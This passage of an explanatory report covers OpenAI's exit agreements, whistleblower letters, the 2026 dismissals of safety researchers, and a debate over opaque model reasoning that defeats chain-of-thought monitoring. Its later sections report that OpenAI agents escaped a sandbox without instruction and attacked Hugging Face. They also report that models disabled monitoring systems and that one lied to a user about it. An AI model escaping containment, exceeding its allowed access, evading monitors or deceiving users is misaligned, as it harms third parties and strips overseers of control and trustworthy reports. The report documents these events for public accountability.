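simeon_c thought it likely that Piper had taken initial hints from the thread, and plausible that it had prompted her reporting. That is his guess, and he asked her to confirm or deny it.

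Altman replied on 18 May that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He apologized for the provision, called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running the company, and said, "I did not know this was happening and I should have." He added that staff had been correcting the paperwork for "the past month or so" and that worried former employees could contact him.

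OpenAI may well never have cancelled anyone's units, but a company doesn't have to carry out a threat that gets nearly everyone to sign. The offer to help people individually also had little appeal for former employees who feared Altman himself, as Piper said many of her interviewees did.

### What the documents added

On 22 May Vox published a second article, based on hundreds of pages that former employees had supplied, the most important of which were signed.

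| Document | Signed by | What it provided |
|---|---|---|
| Separation letter | Jason Kwon, chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, vice president of people | The employee had to sign a release within 60 days to keep vested units |
| Exit agreement | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer | Lifelong non-disparagement and secrecy, in exchange only for equity the employee already had |
| Incorporation papers of the company that handled staff equity, 10 April 2023 | Altman | Broad powers to cancel units and to decide who could sell |

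The first article had established that the clause existed. With the documents, Piper could show that the pressure was company policy and not the work of one aggressive human resources officer. The incorporation papers allowed OpenAI, at its "sole and absolute discretion", to reduce the holdings of anyone it dismissed to zero. Altman's apology had mentioned neither this power nor the threat to block sales. Piper also found the disputed wording in exit papers dated as late as 29 April 2024, during the month in which Altman said staff were already fixing it.

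The signatures made Altman's claim of ignorance harder to believe, but they do not disprove it. Gizmodo wrote that the documents "suggest Altman did know", which is fair if "suggest" is taken literally. Chief executives sign a lot of legal paperwork they haven't read closely, and someone can approve a power in a founding document without knowing how staff later use it. But threatening vested equity is rare, and lawyers do not usually add such a term without being asked. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses had got into papers that Altman signed, and the company did not answer directly. In a message to employees that also leaked, Kwon said the provision dated from 2019 and the team had caught it about a month earlier, and he took the blame for the delay.

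Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, said in an April 2025 court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew about the practice and how involved he was in it, according to Fortune (2025). Markov, who now works at Anthropic, a competitor, made the declaration in support of a brief that twelve former employees filed in Musk's lawsuit. His accusation conflicts with Altman's public statement, and the signatures and dates do not establish what Altman had read.

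### What OpenAI gave up and what stayed in force

OpenAI gave a fuller response on the day the documents appeared. It said it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork, would never take away vested equity, and would release former employees from existing clauses unless the clause was mutual, meaning that the company had also promised not to criticize the employee. It said it was "incredibly sorry" for not changing the language sooner. Kokotajlo would keep his units, which he could not have known when he refused to sign.

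OpenAI then e-mailed former employees, but the wording varied. In one version, OpenAI wrote that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". In another, it released the recipient from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms but, in the recipient's words, "nothing else", which apparently left the secrecy clause in place. One former employee wanted to announce the release publicly, realized that this would reveal the agreement, and asked human resources for permission. OpenAI gave it, but others who did not think to ask may have kept quiet to avoid revealing their agreements.

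This is probably part of why *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* found only five people who had publicly reported a release. It suggested that OpenAI might not have written to everyone. Piper disagreed in a comment. Everyone she knew of who had signed after 2019 had received an e-mail, except people whose clause was mutual, such as Sutskever and probably the former OpenAI staff who lead Anthropic. She said people who had signed before 2019 did not always hear from the company, but could reliably get a release if they asked. Her account is more convincing, because she was in touch with many former employees and few people announce that they have received an e-mail from human resources.

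The legal position was unclear. One recipient of the e-mail pointed out that the original agreement could be changed only in a document that both sides signed, which an e-mail is not. When Piper wrote her second article, OpenAI had also not promised to let former employees sell their units no matter what they had signed or said. It told her only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", and that it did not expect this to change.

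The ordinary confidentiality agreements also remained, and they may matter more for safety than the clause that caused the scandal. A former employee who now works at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had signed the exit agreement and did not remember ever worrying about its financial penalties. This person thought three other things did more to discourage criticism of AI companies: confidentiality agreements covered anything a critic had seen from the inside, the companies could stop collaborating with critics or make life harder for their friends on the staff, and many researchers wanted to be seen as neutral experts, not campaigners. OpenAI's concession in May 2024 changed none of these.

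### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked or still worked at OpenAI. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had previously worked at Anthropic. Seven people signed by name, including Kokotajlo and Hilton. The other six signed anonymously, including all four current OpenAI employees. OpenAI had dropped the non-disparagement clause less than two weeks before, but these employees evidently still saw a risk in giving their names. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter, as SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024) reported.

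The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems but have only weak duties to share this information with governments, and none to share it with the public. Employees could disclose the dangers, but their confidentiality agreements allowed them to raise concerns only with the companies that might be failing to act. Whistleblower laws gave them too little protection because those laws mainly cover illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

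They asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with equity or other benefits that the critic has already earned.
2. The company will provide a process through which current and former employees can raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, and can verify that they remain anonymous.
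3. The company will support open criticism and let employees take concerns about risk to the public, the board, regulators or such an organisation, provided that they protect trade secrets.
4. The company will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI had largely conceded the first principle in May. The fourth would require much more, and the objection to it is serious. An employee who goes public about a risk might be wrong about it, and she might also reveal how a model was trained, which would help competitors, or how to get around its safeguards, which would help attackers.

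The signatories anticipated this and accepted that employees should not release confidential information unnecessarily. They also accepted that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed, but should keep the freedom to go to the public until then. This is reasonable because a company that worries about leaks can reduce them by building a process that people trust. But the letter leaves open who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed, and in practice that would often be the employee with the grievance. The letter mentions trade secrets and intellectual property but not security details, which are covered only by the general promise to avoid unnecessary disclosure.

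Some people who wanted OpenAI to be stricter about secrecy still objected to the exit agreements. Rob Bensinger, whose argument thezvi summarizes, thought that a company building very advanced AI should guard its technical secrets very tightly. But he objected to letting former staff praise the company and never criticize it, because this misleads the public without protecting any secret. His position fits the letter's first principle well but is harder to reconcile with the fourth.

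According to The Decoder, OpenAI had an anonymous integrity hotline and a new Safety and Security Committee, which included Altman. A company-run hotline does not meet the second principle, which also calls for a route to regulators and an independent organisation. OpenAI later published a policy on raising concerns.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, about OpenAI's agreements. The newspaper had obtained a seven-page letter to the SEC's chair describing the complaint. Reuters received a copy of the letter from the office of Senator Chuck Grassley, a longtime advocate for whistleblowers. The whistleblowers had used a formal channel, but the public learned of their complaint informally, through a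 letter passed to reporters.

The complainants relied on an SEC rule that bars companies from hindering anyone who tries to report a possible securities violation to the agency. They alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for such reports, that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and that employees had to waive the rewards the government pays to successful whistleblowers. They asked the SEC to make OpenAI hand over every contract with a non-disclosure term and to fine the company for each improper contract.

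The complaint avoided the problem that the June letter had described. A contract that stops people from talking to a regulator may be illegal even if a dangerous model is not, so the complainants had to prove only what the contracts said, not anything about AI risk. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit paperwork.

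No SEC enforcement action against OpenAI over the agreements appears to have become public. That is little evidence about the merits, since the SEC does not normally comment on investigations and may have closed the matter, reached no conclusion, or never opened an investigation. Grassley later introduced a federal bill that would void such waivers.

### Why OpenAI gave way so quickly

OpenAI made a general promise of release five days after the first Vox article. Another complaint that week had a very different result. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "struggling for compute", the processing power that researchers need for experiments, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A member of the team told TechCrunch that OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the company's computing resources but often refused requests for a fraction of that. Altman and Brockman responded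 with a long statement about their approach to safety, but did not say whether the team had received the promised resources.

The strength of the evidence partly explains this. Piper had contracts, while Leike and his colleague had only their own accounts of what happened inside the company. The contracts were also easier to publish than the screenshots the directors had received in 2023, which would have exposed their source. Hundreds of people had received the standard contract, so a copy with the name removed would not identify who shared it.

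It also helped that the practice was easy to understand. Anyone who has had a job can understand a threat to take back someone's pay. To judge whether a safety team had enough computing power, an outsider would need to know what the team was trying to do, what other teams received and exactly what the company had promised. OpenAI's current employees had a particular reason to care, because they held the same kind of equity and would one day face the same paperwork. Leike's warning to the board a year earlier, about OpenAI's priorities, had not put anyone's savings at risk. Vox's sources described a "firestorm" inside the company over the exit agreements.

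Finally, OpenAI could fix the problem easily. It had to delete a clause, send some emails and promise not to enforce the clause, which it said it had never done. By contrast, giving the safety team its computing power would have taken resources away from products, and giving outsiders access to internal safety tests would have weakened the company's control over what they learned.

Success came quickly after publication, but by Kwon's account the equity provision had been in place since 2019, so the secrecy clause had worked as intended for about five years. Everyone who received the agreement had the evidence, yet it became public only after at least one of them had been willing to lose most of his savings.

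## Researchers dismissed after contact with outside safety researchers, 2024 and 2026

OpenAI has dismissed researchers over what it believed they had told outsiders. In April 2024, it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, a month before its exit agreements governing what former employees could say became public. In the autumn of 2026, it dismissed three more researchers after an inquiry into suspected leaks to an outside safety researcher.

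### Aschenbrenner and Izmailov

Woo and Palazzolo, reporters at the technology news site The Information, heard about the 2024 dismissals from one person with knowledge of the situation. They could not establish what either man had leaked. Aschenbrenner gave his side on a podcast two months later. Introducing his account in *OpenAI #8*, thezvi cautioned that these were the details "at least according to Leopold".

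By his account, he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most valuable secrets. After a security incident, he gave the memo to some board members, and the company formally warned him for doing so. He had also written a brainstorming document about preparing for very advanced AI, checked it for sensitive material, and sent it to three outside researchers for comment. OpenAI treated this as a leak. He said that when he asked what was confidential in the document, the company pointed to a line about planning for such AI by 2027 or 2028. He also said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him, rather than warning him again, because of the memo.

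OpenAI has said that the concerns he raised did not lead to his dismissal, and that it disagrees with many of his later claims about its work. It has not published the document, so outsiders cannot judge how sensitive it was. His account is one-sided, but it is specific, and he admits sending an internal document to people outside the company on his own judgement, which many employers would discipline someone for. It is quite possible that sharing the document gave OpenAI grounds to dismiss him and that the memo made his managers less lenient, in which case both accounts are partly true.

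Much less is known about Izmailov. He worked on AI reasoning and had spent time on the safety team. The dismissals followed an internal investigation, according to Silicon UK's summary of The Information's report. Izmailov does not appear to have given a public account, and nothing published connects him with Aschenbrenner's document. We can therefore learn very little from his case about how OpenAI treats safety researchers in particular.

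Aschenbrenner's dismissal may have been part of a general tightening of security after the leaks that accompanied Altman's removal and return. That is at least as plausible as a purge of Ilya Sutskever's friends, although early coverage emphasized Aschenbrenner's closeness to Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman five months earlier. OpenAI had been preparing to look for leakers for some time. Futurism noted that by mid-January 2024 the company was advertising for an "insider risk investigator", whose duties included analyzing anomalous activity.

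### A proposal to keep models' reasoning readable

The 2026 case grew out of a technical dispute. In late 2024 OpenAI introduced models that write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Each new step depends partly on the text already written, so people who read that text can sometimes see that the model is planning to cheat or get around a restriction.

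Before joining OpenAI, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak co-led a 2025 paper that argued for preserving this opportunity. Jasmine Wang was a co-author, as were leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The three later pressed OpenAI on the subject from inside the company, defending a position that some of its leaders had supported in the paper.

Changing a model's internal design can cause a developer to lose the written record of the model's reasoning. A redesigned model can do more of its reasoning in numbers that no person can read, which researchers call "neuralese", instead of writing each step in words. Such a model may reason for longer and perform better. Balesni described the danger as AI systems becoming much better at "thinking inside their heads".

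*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, published in Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of what followed. It was written by three Wall Street Journal reporters, including Keach Hagey, who had reconstructed the events of 2023. In the summer of 2026, some staff at AI companies were discussing more opaque designs of this kind. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid them. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel, where about two dozen colleagues could see it, including Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as the company's chief scientist.

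By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. He said he circulated it among colleagues and raised it with a senior executive and an OpenAI director. He also said that OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he then sent Greenblatt a copy without the company's secrets. The researchers later wrote that this was part of his job, which included "cross-company work" on OpenAI's commitments to keep AI monitorable, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

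If Balesni's account is accurate, he did nearly everything a company could ask of a worried employee. He argued his case where his superiors could read it, took it to an executive and a director, and got permission before talking to an outsider. Aschenbrenner never claimed to have had such permission. Balesni also had a practical need to talk to outsiders, because he wanted competing companies to make the same promise and no company could arrange that internally.

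The permission still left Balesni with a difficult judgement. If an OpenAI employee urges other companies not to build opaque models, listeners will wonder whether OpenAI is building one. He could remove every technical detail from the document and still reveal something by how worried he seemed in conversation.

### The same two people on Slack and on Signal

Korbak's contact with Greenblatt came about differently. In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI agreed to let the outside evaluator METR investigate. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. Korbak complained internally that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry and put Korbak on the team working with METR. He has described himself as the main technical point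 of contact.

METR then hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help interpret the agents' logs. Korbak said he and Greenblatt communicated on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. METR published its report on 26 August. When Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI about the attack, the company pointed him to the assessments by METR and Redwood, according to a follow-up letter from his office. A few weeks after citing this work to Congress, OpenAI treated part of the working relationship that produced it as misconduct.

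OpenAI had approved the inquiry, so Korbak was doing his job when he used Slack to answer Greenblatt's questions about the logs. The company could read and keep those messages. On Signal, only the two of them could read what they wrote, and if either had turned on disappearing messages, the app would delete them from both phones after a set time.

An invented example shows how a work conversation can lead to an informal disclosure. Greenblatt asks on Slack what an entry in the logs means, and Korbak explains. That evening Greenblatt sends another question on Signal, and Korbak answers that too. A few days later, in the same Signal chat, Greenblatt asks whether OpenAI's next model will still write out its reasoning. If Korbak answers from what he knows as an employee, he has made an informal disclosure, even though neither man decided to set up a secret channel. No public evidence shows that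 they had such an exchange.

Permission covers a particular task, but two people who work together for weeks also talk about other things that interest them both. This was especially likely with Greenblatt, who in a single summer wrote a proposal about opaque models, was Balesni's authorised contact on it, and worked as a contractor reading OpenAI's logs for METR.

This kind of loose conversation can also be very useful to an evaluator. METR could ask OpenAI only about things it already knew to ask about. An employee who casually mentions a second incident, or logs that nobody has requested, can direct an inquiry to the right place. The employee who asked an OpenAI director about the test in India did something similar. The company has reason to fear the same conversation because it can't control what else comes up.

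### The story about Astra and the leak inquiry

On 1 September 2026 The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's newest model, used a new technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. In a post, Pachocki called the report "confused" and raised his own concerns about starting an industry-wide race towards models that nobody can monitor.

The subject reached Congress quickly. In a letter dated 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked what OpenAI had done to assess whether changes to Astra, including "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth", would affect oversight of its agents. Recurrence generally means that a model passes its internal results back through its layers, so it can do more processing before it writes anything. The office also stated that OpenAI had acknowledged that Astra would be less monitorable. If a leak did lead the senator to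 ask about the technique, it informed someone with the power to demand answers, but OpenAI still had good reason to investigate the leak.

The three researchers were unusually outspoken in public that month. On 10 September Balesni posted that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, according to an AFP report in The Standard. The next day Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. Wang warned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. She and 1,385 other people had also signed a petition asking the American government to slow AI development. She guessed that the others made up roughly 8 to 10% of all staff at the leading AI companies.

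Within weeks of The Information's story, an OpenAI official announced internally that the company was investigating the leak. Its security team called in Balesni, Korbak and Wang, among others. According to Balesni, the investigators said they suspected Greenblatt was the leaker and wanted to read the Signal messages the three had exchanged with him. They also asked the three to unlock their personal phones, and saw that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages for their chats with Greenblatt.

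Later accounts are less precise about that "some". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, says investigators found the setting in the chats of all three. Only Balesni and Korbak are on record as having been told it was a reason for their dismissal.

About a week after the phone checks, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. Korbak wrote that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. OpenAI announced the dismissals on 1 October without naming anyone. In a statement to CBS News, it said it had found that three people "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). It also alleged a pattern of misconduct.

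### The letter and the reasons each researcher heard

The researchers then wrote to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, and published the letter on 8 October. They asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, to preserve its ability to monitor its most capable models, and to continue to let its safety researchers talk openly with their counterparts elsewhere. They also asked for written guidance on how employees may work with outside safety groups, so that nobody had to guess "where the shifting lines now are" (quoted by thezvi).

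None of these requests concerned their own jobs. That makes the letter a little more credible as an expression of safety concerns, but it is not evidence of what they had or had not told Greenblatt. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations and had not dismissed anyone for making them.

The table shows the reason each researcher reports for their dismissal, alongside OpenAI's position. The researchers' accounts come from their posts, as The Indian Express (2026) reported them, and from their statements to the Wall Street Journal.

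| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | Researcher's answer | OpenAI's public position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | The way he communicated with METR; contact with a third party through "unsanctioned channels"; disappearing messages | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are ordinary security practice | Signal was not an approved tool, but its use was not the sole reason |
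| Mikita Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations; disappearing messages | OpenAI had authorised the contact, and he leaked no intellectual property | The same as for Korbak |
| Jasmine Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's e-mail | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, opened one sensitive message by mistake, reported it at once and told nobody else what it contained | The company had no problem with the access itself |

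In a general statement published on 9 October, OpenAI said all three researchers had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the investigation had uncovered a significant breach of trust beyond what their letter described. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns or speaking out. It would not discuss details because it generally keeps individual employment matters private. Korbak said OpenAI told him the reason for his dismissal only verbally, and all three say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

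Wang's case is the hardest to reconcile with OpenAI's account. She has said that she got access to the e-mail through recruiting work and asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove it. If OpenAI had no problem with the access, it must have objected to how she used it or to something else. In the same statement of 9 October, OpenAI promised to be "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith. If her version is complete, that promise should have covered her. Otherwise, OpenAI knows something about her conduct that neither side has made public.

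The podcaster Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argued that the reasons OpenAI gave the researchers were probably pretexts, since they were weak and differed from person to person even though the meetings took place at the same time. The simultaneous meetings do suggest a single decision. But the different reasons are weaker evidence than he claims, because investigators who search several people's devices for one leak may easily find a different violation on each. OpenAI later told the public that there was a larger reason than those it had given the researchers, but would not name it. Wiblin's argument is more persuasive on this point.

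thezvi suggests that the company may have learned from 2024. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him exactly what he had done wrong, and when he repeated this in public, OpenAI looked worse. A company with that experience might well decide to explain less the next time, whether its reasons were good or bad.

### The case for secrecy

An architecture is unusually easy to leak because a design idea can fit in a sentence, whereas stealing a finished model requires copying an enormous file, which security software has a reasonable chance of noticing. If a competitor learns that OpenAI has made a certain kind of recurrence work, it knows where to put its own researchers, even without OpenAI's code. The damage is the same if the employee who revealed it was only trying to make AI safer.

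Developers other than OpenAI also worry about leaks. When Anthropic gave METR staff access much like that of its own employees, it still withheld model architectures because it thought them especially likely to leak. Aschenbrenner's memo had made a similar argument about OpenAI's secrets in general. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that a few weeks before the dismissals became public, a Saudi national was arrested for allegedly bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms. The arrest does not prove that he did it, and his nationality does not show that any government sent him. Still, it would be strange for OpenAI to be relaxed about where its staff discuss unreleased designs.

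Disappearing messages make an inquiry much harder because investigators cannot tell from an empty chat whether two people were arranging lunch or discussing Astra. If the company simply takes the employee's word, a real leaker can escape by changing one setting. This is a good reason to forbid the setting in conversations about confidential work, but it does not justify inferring guilt from an empty chat. OpenAI has not explained how much weight it gave to the missing messages.

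Korbak replied that using disappearing messages on Signal is considered a "basic security best practice" throughout Silicon Valley. He has a point, since someone who steals or hacks a phone can read only the messages still on it. But the company was guarding against insiders who give secrets away, and keeping messages helps protect against them. An approved encrypted app that saved a copy for the company would have partly addressed both risks.

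It is also unclear why Korbak and Greenblatt needed Signal when they already had OpenAI's Slack. The most likely reason is convenience, because people check their phones in the evening. How good an excuse that is depends on whether OpenAI had clearly told its staff to use only approved tools. The spokeswoman said only that Signal "wasn't approved", which could mean that a rule prohibited it or that nobody had put it on a list.

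### Testing the two accounts

OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the researchers say employees had to guess. This would be the easiest disputed point to settle, because OpenAI could publish the rules in force in August 2026 on contact with METR's contractors and on messaging apps without revealing anything about the three individuals. It does not appear to have published them.

The suspicion about Greenblatt is that one of the researchers gave him confidential information about the design and that he passed it to The Information. All three researchers deny the first claim. Greenblatt denies the second, and told the Journal that he never shares such information with reporters. OpenAI would need only the first claim to establish a breach of policy, but both to explain the leak through Greenblatt. METR later hired him, and OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, so neither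 organisation seems to regard him as a proven leaker. This is weak evidence in his favour, since both had other reasons for what they did.

The researchers also lost evidence that might have cleared them, because a setting on their phones deleted the chats. If Greenblatt's copies were deleted too, he cannot help them. Aschenbrenner, the company and three other people could still read Aschenbrenner's document, but nobody may ever be able to reconstruct the chats.

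The researchers argue that OpenAI punished them for their views. The timing gives this some support, because the company removed three of its most outspoken safety researchers at once, less than a month after their most critical posts. But some overlap between critics and those dismissed would be likely even if the company were not hostile to critics. An investigator looking for employees who chatted with Greenblatt would mostly find people who worried about safety, because they had a reason to talk to him. The security team also questioned others, who apparently kept their jobs. The investigators may have found something particular about these three, or the company may have chosen to punish the most outspoken critics to deter others.

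Korbak had been complaining internally for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, and he believes this is why it dismissed him. Balesni wrote that the company had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. He sounded less certain after the Journal's article appeared, writing that part of him wished it had been "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", in a post quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Given the events of that summer, this explanation is not far-fetched, and it would not require a plot against safety researchers or a serious leak by any of the three.

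The most difficult problem is that the safety concern and the trade secret were largely the same fact. Most of the criticism that the exit agreements suppressed revealed no technology, but an employee can hardly warn outsiders that a new design hides a model's reasoning without revealing that the design exists. The concern also had a basis. The Hans India reports that OpenAI later disclosed two cases in which its models disabled monitoring systems during a task, and that in one of them Astra reportedly lied to the user about it.

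A company can tell outsiders how much harder a model is to monitor without explaining the mechanism, and OpenAI says its published system card for Astra is part of its work on monitorability. This works well once the company has decided to disclose the problem. It helps less before then, when an employee with a concern has to ask the company's permission to describe it. Balesni and Korbak were arguing at that earlier stage, before colleagues and managers had agreed that certain designs should be off limits.

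The public does not know what the deleted messages contained, who spoke to The Information, what the larger breach of trust was, or whether OpenAI has tolerated the same use of Signal by employees who were not critics. OpenAI may know the answers to the last two. Unless it shows its evidence to someone both sides trust, outsiders can only choose whom to believe. According to thezvi, most of those who commented believed the researchers, which he attributed to the company's record.

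### Inquiries since October

On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Casar, wrote to Altman about the dismissal of what they called "apparent whistleblowers". They sent 11 sets of questions and wanted answers by 13 November. Constantin reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. An answer would begin to show whether OpenAI applies its rules evenly. The lawmakers also wanted Altman to promise not to dismiss people for sharing safety information.

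No reply to that letter appears to have become public, nor has any lawsuit or settlement involving the three researchers. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, but over an alleged failure to contain experimental AI systems, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. OpenAI disputes the allegations. The case could eventually bring internal messages from that summer into court, as Musk's lawsuit did with messages from 2023, but the court might never need to consider why the three researchers lost their jobs.

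On 16 November OpenAI did sign agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The agreements provide some of the written rules the letter had asked for, but the rules are strict. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the assessors get no access to Slack, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so.

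Under these terms, an employee who talks to an approved assessor at least knows the company has allowed the conversation. The terms also make a chance remark much less likely to reach the public. All three dismissed researchers objected that the structure would make it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wanted.

### What is known of the chilling effect

The evidence that the dismissals had a chilling effect at OpenAI, discouraging other employees from speaking up, is testimony, most of it second-hand. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues said they were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. The three wrote in their letter that dismissals as abrupt as theirs were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past". Wang said she worried that employees would be too afraid to tell the auditors "what's really going on".

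Some former OpenAI employees agree, including Pamela Mishkin, who called the dismissals a clear effort to undermine the company's commitments on outside evaluators and said they would chill dissent. She and the three researchers are all critics of the company, and none of them can observe what current staff now choose not to say. OpenAI disputes their account and says that safety debates take place there every day and are "often spirited and highly critical".

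Korbak's post of 11 September is useful evidence because he wrote it before he had any dispute over his dismissal. In it he criticized his employer and praised it for letting him do so, so the praise was probably not flattery. His remark suggests that OpenAI's researchers spoke fairly freely until that month.

Nobody appears to have measured whether they lost it. OpenAI could compare how many concerns its staff raised, or how many of them spoke to outside evaluators, before and after 1 October. A drop would be hard to interpret, because fewer reports could mean fewer problems. thezvi observed in October that people still at OpenAI had not commented on the dismissals. They may have been frightened, following legal advice, or aware of something that made them think the company was right.

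## Internal warnings at OpenAI that became public in 2026, and the resignations that followed

On 29 September 2026, two days before OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, The New York Times published *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported that two employees had e-mailed top executives months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The employees worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models while testing their capabilities.

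Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to the longer version of the story in DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The employees said the company then added no security measures. The story describes a worry about monitoring, but it is unclear exactly what the employees had asked for. They might have wanted anything from a month's delay to a fix that would take one engineer an afternoon, and refusing the small fix would be much harder to defend.

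The word "ignored" in the headline is slightly inaccurate, since the executives did answer the concern but put the release date first. That is probably worse for them than an unread e-mail would be, because it means somebody decided to do it.

Reporters saw the e-mails, and the two employees spoke to The Times anonymously, without OpenAI's permission. They had first told their superiors, as companies usually want. Their concern became an informal disclosure only when someone showed the e-mails to a reporter. Outsiders have only a paraphrase, so they cannot see who received the e-mails or whether anyone later sent a fuller reply. The Times told its readers that it is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. But OpenAI did not dispute the e-mails in the reply that the paper published.

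In that reply, spokesman Drew Pusateri said OpenAI took any security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting safety issues. He added that it had slowed some AI development, was strengthening security in research and testing, and recognized "a need to move faster". The two employees had already gone to the company's top executives, so pointing to internal channels does little to answer them.

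### What other people had reported

Outside researchers told the Times that OpenAI had been slow to listen to them too. In July the security company Hacktron used an Anthropic model to help find a way into OpenAI's systems, and told OpenAI. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote in a shared Slack channel that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologized, and OpenAI paid them $6,500.

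In September the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security, reported a bug that could expose a user's entire ChatGPT history on a compromised device. Although the bug was well documented, the report stalled in OpenAI's official programme for such findings. It reached the right engineers only after Patrick Wardle, an analyst at the foundation, contacted Stuckey and some friends at the company, who were all responsive.

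Neither flaw concerned whether anyone was monitoring the models under test. The flaws make it more believable that OpenAI was slow to act on warnings in general, but they don't confirm what the two employees wrote about monitoring.

In November, NDTV carried a Reuters report titled *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its sandboxes, the closed environments in which researchers stress-test new models. Employees often modified these tools for their own work, and the company did not always check the changes. The three were worried about outsiders getting in, whereas in July the agents got out, but a badly checked sandbox could allow either. OpenAI said that it "now" reviews its internal tools regularly, which leaves unclear when the reviews began.

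Five people also told Reuters that staff had been complaining to executives and directors about security since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. Leopold Aschenbrenner shared a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" with directors after an outsider hacked into the company and took details of GPT-4. OpenAI told Reuters that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the programme "doing its job".

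### The attack and what the e-mails added

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing experimental models in an environment that should have had no internet access. Agents running on those models escaped, and about 700 of them took part in a roughly two-and-a-half-day attack on Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had instructed them to do this. OpenAI has said it learned that it had lost control of the agents only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

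| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Months before July | Two employees e-mail executives about monitoring |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its agents were responsible |
| 29 September | The New York Times reports on the e-mails |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) gives the dates of the attack and of Hugging Face's disclosure. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) gives the date of OpenAI's announcement.

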